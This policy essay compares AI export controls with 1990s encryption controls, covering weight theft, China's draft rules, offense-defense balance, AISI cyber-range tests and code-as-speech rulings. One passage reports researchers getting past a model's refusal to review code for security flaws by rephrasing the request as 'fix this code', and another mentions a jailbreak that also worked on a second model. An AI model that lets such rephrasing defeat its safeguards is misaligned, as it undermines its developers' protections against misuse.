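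An AI model's weights can be stored in a file small enough to steal. A model with two trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes if each parameter takes one byte, so it would fit on a portable drive. A thief could send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, or more slowly to avoid attention. In 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for everyone, much as PGP had spread.

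Someone with stolen weights can run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competing system, according to a Just Security article about model outputs. The developer can no longer refuse that person's requests or close their account.

Running stolen weights requires hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 25 of them to hold a two-terabyte model. That would rule out most individuals but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Serving such a model to millions of customers takes many more chips, so chip controls can limit how widely a thief uses the model even if they can't prevent all use.

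### Open weights

Nobody has to steal published model weights, and no government can recall them. A government can do little more than tell people under its authority to stop using the model. An article in Lawfare reports that the US defense bill of December 2025 ordered DeepSeek's models removed from Pentagon systems within 30 days. Removing them protects the Pentagon from whatever risk the models pose to their users, but it doesn't affect anyone else who has downloaded them.

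Officials could instead require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model. The 2025 Just Security article objects that this would destroy the openness that makes these models useful and still fail to keep them from foreigners, who could steal them or get them through intermediaries. It proposes that developers assess each model's risks before deciding how to release it. For example, a model that could help someone design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers. This is more practical than screening everyone who downloads a model, but it becomes much less useful if even one developer releases a dangerous model openly.

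AI models resemble encryption software less as they age, because they fall behind quickly as companies release better ones. A sound encryption program with 128-bit keys from 1996 still protects messages well, so a foreigner who got one had no need for another. A government that fails to stop the release of one AI model can still deny foreigners most of the advantage of later models, though people could still use the old one to do the same harm as before.

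### API access

An AI provider can easily cut off everyone's API access at once, but cutting off only some people is hard. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide within hours of receiving the June letter, whereas the government in the 1990s could not have disabled anyone's copy of PGP. French President Macron complained at the June G7 summit that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to National Law Review.

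Selecting by nationality is much harder. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, points out that customers need little more than an email address to sign up for an account and can disguise their location with a VPN, which routes their connection through another country. The order also did nothing to stop an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

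The company running a cloud-hosted model is a chokepoint. R Street Institute goes too far in concluding that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, and that a cloud service has none. It also warns that Washington has shown it can cut off American models at any time, which would be impossible without one. Providers could demand proof of identity, as banks do, or admit only approved organisations, the approach the government took when it let listed American institutions back onto Mythos 5. Such restrictions would stop casual users and make distillation harder, at a high cost to a business with hundreds of millions of customers.

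Losing access to one American model matters less if there is a good substitute. In *Model Panic*, R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. In June, according to the institute, the jailbreak that worried officials also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they did not restrict. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the government's reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while other models had comparable abilities. That may be part of the explanation, but he also reports that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, so officials may have relented because they got something they wanted.

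Foreign developers were quick to advertise substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order and promoted it as something any business could download and run itself. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present these releases as responses to the order, but nobody trains such a model overnight. The companies already had the models and used the order to market them.

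Encryption was easier to control in one respect, because most people abroad had no convenient substitute for American software. A customer who loses access to an American chatbot today can easily switch to a Chinese one, though it may not be as good.

### Can anyone contain digital goods?

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on intangible goods such as software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gives two reasons to expect controls on other new technologies to fare badly too: the technologies are largely intangible, and private companies, which often resist government control, now do most of the innovating.

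The argument is right about published weights but less convincing about digital goods in general. The encryption controls held back strong encryption in ordinary products for several years because the government could pressure a few large companies. The most capable closed models also come from a few large companies, whose customers never receive the software. These models should therefore be technically easier to control than Netscape's browser was, although foreign competition is stronger.

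Against the claim that AI can't be contained, Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Judging by the physical facts, chipmaking machines are the easiest to control, since one company makes the best ones and nobody can copy them quickly. Finished chips come next, followed by large data centres. Controls on models have to come before publication, while the weights are still on the developer's own servers.

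Khawam's argument is stronger than a general claim that software can't be contained, because it doesn't depend on every part of the supply chain being controllable. But controls at the right point may still fail to achieve their purpose. Stopping the sale of ASML's machines can delay a Chinese chip factory for years without affecting a model that a Chinese company has already trained and published.

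A chokepoint can also work against the United States. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, and leads in batteries and building power grids. American chip controls do not reduce US dependence on China in these areas, and China could restrict its own exports in return.

### Do other governments cooperate?

In the 1990s, any country with competent programmers could produce strong encryption, so the controls needed an impossible amount of international agreement. Controls on advanced chips mainly need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the foreign direct product rule gives the US government some power over companies in countries that are less willing to cooperate.

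Allies still don't cooperate fully. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists inconsistent implementation among allies as one of the problems weakening the controls. Equipment makers lose Chinese customers when they comply, so their governments have a reason to read the rules narrowly.

The supply of open models depends mainly on China, whose companies publish most of the leading ones. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed their own export controls. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI items.

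The most important item for open models covers the core technology of large models, including weights, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk explains that a model would come under the rule if it met any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, safety or amount of use.

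The first test matches the one in the repealed American control on weights, and no released Chinese model was thought to meet it when the draft appeared. The parameter test covers more models. ChinaTalk names four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Chinese developers often use a design called "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each token. A very large model can then be trained with relatively little computing, so counting operations makes it look weaker than it is.

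A company could avoid the parameter test by building a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters, as Nvidia built the A800 to fit under a US export limit. The top-ten test would make that less useful, but the draft doesn't specify which rankings count, and rankings often differ.

Sources also differ on whether size or rank alone would bring a model under the rule. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) suggests that a large or highly ranked model would need a licence only if it was also trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on such data as a separate ground for control, which would make the rule much broader. The law firm's reading is more detailed and agrees with ChinaTalk's.

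The draft would not completely stop Chinese companies from publishing open models. It does not cover technology that is already public. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* also quotes a ministry spokesperson promising automatic licences for cases involving open-source development, so companies could go ahead with those exports once they had registered them. ChinaTalk notes that exempting public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

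China's draft export controls are almost the reverse of the American approach of June 2026. The United States restricted foreigners' use of two models through an API but never enforced its only written control on exporting closed weights. China would require licences to export weights, but access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps would remain outside the restrictions, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though The Straits Times reports that a Chinese provider that owned the servers could qualify for an automatic licence.

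Beijing also wants to keep Chinese technology from leaving through company takeovers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese officials later had the deal reversed. According to ChinaTalk, a similar deal would need an export licence under the new scheme, even if the company had moved abroad. In the 1990s, American export law did little to stop companies from moving their encryption work abroad.

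Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, including those in progress when the draft appeared. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warned in November that it was still unclear which technologies and activities this requirement covered. Public comment closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

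Chinese developers have begun to limit what they release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the ability of new models to help with cyberattacks. The proposed ban would cover exports of certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure and government systems, so caution about the coming rules is a plausible explanation. But Alibaba may also have kept its weights private because it can earn more by selling access. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave another reason, saying that models would soon be able to do real harm.

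China's controls would help the United States keep powerful models from criminals and smaller hostile states, because they would stop Chinese companies from publishing such models. Ding and Anderson cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. But the controls would do nothing to keep advanced AI from China itself, which is the main purpose of the American chip restrictions.

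Graylin and Rosenwasser report that after Washington allowed some exports of H200 chips, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, even though the H200 was better than the Chinese chips available. They take this as a sign that China isn't putting the race to build the most powerful AI ahead of everything else. Discouraging these purchases would also give Chinese chipmakers customers and money to improve their products. If they succeed, the United States will lose much of its control over the supply of AI chips.

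In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that the Chinese draft shows Beijing can shut off the flow of open models even if it doesn't want to now. That is true of future models, but people abroad can keep using the ones they have already downloaded.

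## Is advanced AI an offensive or a defensive technology?

Critics of the AI controls cite the encryption controls as a warning. Supporters can reply that encryption only protects people, so restricting it left them less protected. They can argue that an AI model, by contrast, can break into a computer network or explain how to grow a virus, so keeping it from foreigners makes sense even if keeping encryption from them did not.

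This reply is partly right, but encryption has also helped attackers, and whether an AI model does more for attackers or defenders depends on the target. A company can repair a flaw that a model finds in its software, but nobody can repair the human body's weakness to a new virus in the same way.

### Did encryption only protect people?

Encryption software protects everyone who uses it and can't break into anything. Its users include drug dealers and hostile governments, which worried American officials in the 1990s. When the NSA intercepted a foreign message, the agency was the attacker and encryption was the defence. The export controls were meant to keep some of those defences weak.

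Criminals also use encryption to attack people. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. It typically encrypts the files with a new key, then encrypts that key with the criminals' public key, so only they can recover it. This works because the encryption is strong. If the program used 40-bit keys, the victim could try them all.

Even so, encryption helps defenders much more than attackers, because a longer key takes little extra computation to use but makes the encryption much harder to break. A ransomware gang has to break into a network before it can encrypt the victim's files, and a victim with good backups can restore them without paying, although the gang may still threaten to publish them. Restricting encryption therefore left ordinary people worse protected. But a defensive technology can still do harm, and encryption also makes criminals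 harder to catch.

### Jervis's two questions

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about why countries that only want to be safe can end up threatening one another. He thought it depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, as with a fortress that can't move, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. But when attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even a peaceful country has a reason to strike first.

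The second question matters for export licensing because officials can allow defensive uses and block offensive ones only if they can tell the two apart before the sale.

The first question is hard to answer because "advantage" has several meanings. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) uses a common definition from international relations, the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings, such as how likely attacks are and how much damage each one does. These can move in opposite directions. For example, AI could make small break-ins more common and disastrous ones rarer.

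That paper concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the sensible goal is to help defenders either way. This is good advice for people who write security software, but less helpful to a licensing official, who has to decide whether letting a foreign company use a particular model would help or hurt defenders.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when both sides invest more in several kinds of conflict, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a few soldiers guard a long border. If both armies grow a little, the invader gains because it can mass its troops at a gap. If both keep growing, the defender eventually has enough soldiers to cover the whole border and leave no gaps.

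### Who finds the flaw first?

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the same idea to software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently find a share *p* of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which on average is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance of at least one |
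|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As flaw-finding tools improve, they help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and further improvement helps the defender. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender isn't safe until nearly all of them have been found.

The table assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, and in practice many don't. If an organisation installs only half the available repairs, or patches, the attacker in the 99 per cent row has about 50 usable flaws instead of one. Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while, since they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if companies invest in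 defence. A small hospital that never updates its computers, for example, gets little benefit from better tools for finding flaws.

The table is also too pessimistic because it assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. Two people who run the same AI model on the same program will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who runs the model first and repairs everything it finds therefore leaves little for an attacker who runs it later. Who gets access to a model first may matter more than how good the model is.

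*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes legal scholar Peter Swire's argument about when secrecy helps defenders. An army that publishes a map of its land mines loses their protection and learns little from readers. A software company can't expect to keep the flaws in its code secret for long, and if it publishes the code, readers' reports help its programmers fix them. This favours giving defenders access to tools that find flaws, provided someone fixes the flaws they find.

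On Jervis's second question, software looks much worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious users find and exploit them. Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the person intends to repair it or exploit it.

### The British attack tests

The best public evidence on what AI models can do for an attacker comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and instructs a model to take control of them.

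One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance and ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, which has deliberate weaknesses and no active defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. Over ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

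A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April after getting stuck on the ordinary computing sections, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded within weeks.

The institute has since built harder ranges, and the hardest so far is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, explains that the designers planted no route through the network, so a model had to find its own. The range represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for its offices, management systems and laboratories. Internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and software on each machine blocks suspicious activity. The model has to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research network's chief administrator,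 which on Windows can often be used in place of the password itself.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
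| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's total excludes one attempt that an unrelated technical fault cut short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI and its partners had spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

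The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the models from helping with attacks. A mistake in the network's router let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. The testers also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

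Most importantly, nobody was monitoring the network. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an alert security team plenty of time to notice it, though many organisations don't have such a team. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned against taking the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

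AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A skilled person guiding the model, or a larger budget, could improve them. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time an expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that pace too. They solved the longest tasks so reliably that AISI could no longer measure their limits properly.

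These tests show that attacking has become much cheaper, but they can't show that attackers are winning, because AISI never had a model defend the network. A fair test of the balance between offense and defense would use the same model for both.

### Attack and defence outside the laboratory

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that AI let them attack faster, more persistently and at lower cost, but not do anything an ordinary attacker couldn't already do. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said a November attack that disrupted Britain's benefits department appeared to involve AI tools, though investigators had not published any findings.

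If attackers mostly use old weaknesses, defenders can stop them by installing existing patches and don't need the best AI model. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, which would be a big change for the many that take weeks.

Defenders have also used AI models successfully. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to check a test version of its own research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real problems. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic also launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview.

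This evidence shows that AI helps defenders find problems, but not how much safer this makes them. AISI was checking a platform it controlled, with expert staff ready to make repairs. A hospital that buys its software from a dozen suppliers has to wait for each to issue a patch, then test whether the patch breaks anything. AI can speed up some of that work, but someone still has to decide when the intensive care unit's computers can be shut down to install the patches.

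### Biology can't be patched

The argument for giving defenders access first is much weaker in biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software can repair every copy over the internet, but researchers who discover that a virus could evade human immunity have to develop a vaccine or drug, test it on people, manufacture it and persuade billions of people to take it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines less than a year after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast, but the disease had already killed well over a million people.

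A better model may not help the defender much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave might not easily find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

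The practical skill needed to make a biological weapon is what protects people at present. An attacker has to keep cells alive, avoid contamination and work out why an experiment failed, and reading about these tasks is not the same as doing them. AISI reports that models now outperform people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. If beginners mainly lacked that knowledge, an AI model should help them a lot.

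In a randomised trial published in 2026, researchers gave 153 novices tasks in a real laboratory and let some of them use AI models from mid-2025. There was no statistically significant difference on the main outcome between novices who had AI and those who didn't. This is the best evidence so far against the fear that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a virologist, because the trial measured what people did in the laboratory instead of which questions a model could answer.

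The trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect, though. Suppose the researchers had split the participants evenly and 10 per cent of those without AI had succeeded. The AI group would have needed a success rate of about 27 per cent for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training. And models have improved since mid-2025. In cyber, OpenAI's models went in a single generation from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it.

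In one respect, AI restrictions are easier to design for biology than for computer security. Vaccine research and weapons research overlap, but very few people need to know how to make a virus spread more easily, so a model that refuses to explain it inconveniences hardly anyone. Refusing to look for flaws in code, however, makes a model much less useful to every programmer who wants to fix them.

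### Military uses

A model that recognises tanks in satellite photographs can choose targets for a missile strike or give early warning of an invasion. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between offence and defence varied a good deal from one military technology to another, with missiles likely to favour the attacker. "Military AI" is therefore too broad a category to classify as either offensive or defensive.

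Chips are even harder to classify than models. A data centre in Shanghai could use the same chips to design a drone swarm, improve an air-defence radar or forecast the weather, and American officials have no practical way to license the chips for weather forecasting alone.

But the case for the chip controls doesn't really depend on whether AI is offensive. If the United States thinks it might one day fight China, it has a reason to deny China good air defences as well as good missiles. The encryption controls followed the same logic, restricting a defensive technology because of who would use it. People who justify the chip controls by arguing that AI is a weapon therefore make their case harder to prove than it needs to be.

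### Do export limits disarm foreign defenders?

The 12 June order cutting off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made this argument public. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised a letter asking the Trump administration to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he told a reporter, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

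Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also signed. She had read the research paper that reportedly prompted the order, because Anthropic had asked for her opinion of it. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account. The researchers used some programs with publicly known flaws and others with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but when they told it to "fix this code", it did. Through several manual steps, they then turned its answers into scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

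Moussouris says that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is ordinary defensive work that programmers do every day. She argues that a model that can't help with this work is worse for defenders. She also thinks the controls do nothing to slow attackers, who can use foreign and open-weight models.

Her first claim is persuasive but incomplete. A script that tests whether a program still has a flaw can also show an attacker which computers haven't installed the fix, and sometimes how to break into them. The researchers also got around Fable 5's safeguard simply by rephrasing their request. Officials had some reason to be concerned, but they had no way to remove the dangerous use without removing the useful one.

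Her second claim goes too far. She expects many rival models to match Fable 5 and Mythos "within months", so attackers without access would have had to use worse models until then. That delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their software with the better models. But the order also took those models away from foreign defenders, and American defenders lost them too because Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone.

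Excluding foreigners from advanced AI also harms Americans, because programmers all over the world maintain the free software that American companies rely on. If a volunteer in Berlin uses an AI model to find and fix a flaw in a widely used program, American hospitals get the repair too. Limiting foreign access to fighter aircraft doesn't harm Americans in this way, because a German air force with worse aircraft doesn't make American aircraft worse.

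Moussouris has both expertise and a stake in the question. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate an earlier international control on hacking tools, but her company also sells services for managing software flaws. Many of the people who signed the letter are in a similar position, because their work gives them both a reason to want the best tools and an understanding of what losing them would do.

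### Giving defenders a head start

Officials and AI companies can try to delay a model's wide release while still giving defenders access to it. A company first gives a new model to organisations it has vetted, such as the makers of operating systems and web browsers. They repair the flaws the model finds, and the company releases it more widely later. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic did roughly this, withholding Mythos from the public and later releasing Fable 5 with safeguards that passed sensitive questions to older, weaker models.

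Whether this works depends on how long the head start lasts. The Decoder reports that, in AISI's results, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones. Suppose defenders get a model in January and an equally good open model appears in August. A supplier that finds a flaw in February and issues a patch in April protects every customer who installs it by July. A factory that updates its machines once a year, in December, is exposed for at least four months.

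A head start can end sooner if another company catches up. By May, a month after AISI published the Mythos results, GPT-5.5 had equalled the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Epoch AI cites sceptics who point out that no cyber catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, so perhaps defenders never needed the head start. The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because the public version had safeguards and criminals take time to adopt new tools.

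Once a comparable open model appears, safeguards and vetting no longer protect anyone, and price is unlikely to stop attackers. The Decoder reports that AISI paid about $46 to run one long cyber test on the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The cheap models were less capable, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with them. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI expects that in 2027 open models may reach the ability it saw in Zero Energy.

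OpenAI's August open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, calls this period the "defenders' window" and urges organisations to use it to repair weaknesses that have built up over years. Companies that sell AI models have an interest in describing the models as a solution to the problem the models create. The advice is still sound, because the open models will arrive whether or not organisations follow it.

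Staged access also requires deciding who gets access first. Large technology companies are an obvious choice, since one repair to Windows protects hundreds of millions of people. The government's list of 26 June covered major American firms and agencies, but not the foreign volunteers who maintain a lot of important software. In a later post, Moussouris called for much broader access for defenders and complained that strict safeguards block them along with everyone else. Vetting more people would give more defenders access, but each addition raises the chance of admitting an attacker.

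### Which restrictions do these arguments support?

Someone who thinks AI will mostly help defend software should oppose cutting foreigners off from models that find flaws, and should favour spending money on fixing the flaws instead, especially for organisations that can't afford a security team. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* takes a version of this position, arguing that governments should worry less about denying rivals chips and more about monitoring AI systems and securing them against misuse.

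Garfinkel and Dafoe's account suggests that, in software, attackers gain first and defenders catch up later. If so, a temporary restriction makes more sense. It should give defenders access based on what they do, regardless of where they live, and last only while the best open models lag behind the restricted ones. The same pattern would also justify delaying the publication of model weights for some months. The restriction can't be permanent, because each month of delay helps less once the important repairs are finished.

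A head start is of little use in biology, so the restriction there should be narrow and lasting. Developers would refuse to give almost anyone the little help that matters for making a weapon, and would not publish the weights of a model that could provide it. Nationality is a poor test for access because an American can release a virus as easily as a foreigner can. The trial of novices is a reason to keep the restriction narrow until there is better evidence that the models help people succeed in the laboratory.

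The military argument supports chip controls aimed at particular rivals, even if a rival would use the chips only to defend itself. It gives no reason to stop a Canadian engineer from using Fable 5 to fix code.

The June order fits none of these well. Officials reportedly acted over a cyber risk, but they restricted people by nationality, made no initial exception for defenders and set no public date for lifting the order. The best argument for the order is that officials needed to stop everything for a few days while they worked out how serious the problem was. That might justify the first weekend, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

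## Do the court rulings on encryption code protect AI models?

The courts did not strike down the encryption controls by ruling that code is speech, though people often say they did. One federal appeals court ruled against the licensing of source code in May 1999, but the ruling never took effect and the court withdrew it less than five months later. Another held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but left open whether the government could restrict its export anyway. These cases would help an AI company argue that the Constitution limits what officials can do to it, but would not be enough for the company to win.

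### The book and the disk

The State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a book of encryption code but not a disk of the same code. He appealed within the department for a year and then sued. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected all his claims.

Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk. He then asked why the government was restricting it. If officials restrict speech because of its ideas, courts apply a very strict test that the government usually fails. If officials have another reason, courts apply a less strict test from the 1968 case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card. The free-speech group FIRE explains in *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* that the Supreme Court upheld O'Brien's conviction because the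 government had punished him for destroying the card, whatever message he meant to send. Under the O'Brien test, a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and limit speech no more than that interest requires.

Richey thought the encryption rules easily passed the First Amendment test, because officials wanted to keep foreign messages readable and didn't care what ideas the code expressed. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey called this a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and refused to weigh it. He also thought it rational to treat the disk more strictly than the book, because typing or scanning printed code takes time.

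In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court because the Commerce Department had taken over the controls (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997). It wanted the lower court to consider Karn's administrative-law claim under the new rules first, so it did not rule on Richey's view of the First Amendment. Other judges may find his reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

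### Bernstein and prior restraint

Daniel Bernstein wrote his encryption program, Snuffle, as a graduate student at Berkeley, partly to protest the export rules. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything until someone added one. The State Department still told him he needed a licence to export the code, an English explanation of it and his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued.

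His lawyers argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Even if officials approve most applications, people may censor themselves to stay on good terms with whoever decides the next one.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can operate a computer. Fletcher answered that people write source code to be read, and that another program has to translate it before a computer can run it. She also thought the government's argument was too broad, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and that shouldn't give officials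 the power to license speech.

The government can sometimes justify a licensing scheme for speech if it includes enough safeguards. The panel took its list from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship:

- Officials must decide within a short, fixed time.
- A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
- The government must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove its case there.

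Judges disagree about whether the third safeguard is always necessary, but the encryption rules lacked the first two. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. No judge could review a refusal. The panel also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that hardly limited them.

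A government can also defend a prior restraint by showing that publication would cause immediate and irreparable harm to the country. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. In Bernstein's case, the government didn't claim that publication would be nearly that dangerous.

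Fletcher said much software isn't expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Judge Myron Bright, who cast the majority's second vote, said he recognised the validity of the dissent. The dissenter, Judge Thomas Nelson, thought most people export encryption code to give someone a tool, and that hardly anyone reads it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules violated his own rights as a scholar, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

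In May 1999, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported the ruling under the headline *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The headline was reasonable at the time, but on 30 September the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the government relaxed its rules on public source code in January 2000 and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court.

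According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein also challenged the new rules, and Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled against him in 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning that the rules hadn't harmed him in a way that let him sue. In his own history on cr.yp.to, Bernstein writes that she dismissed the case because the dispute wasn't ripe for a decision. Either way, he lost because the rules no longer threatened him enough. McCullagh (2003) reported for CNET that the Bush administration had promised not to enforce parts of them. Both case histories contradict the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who writes that the government settled with Bernstein.

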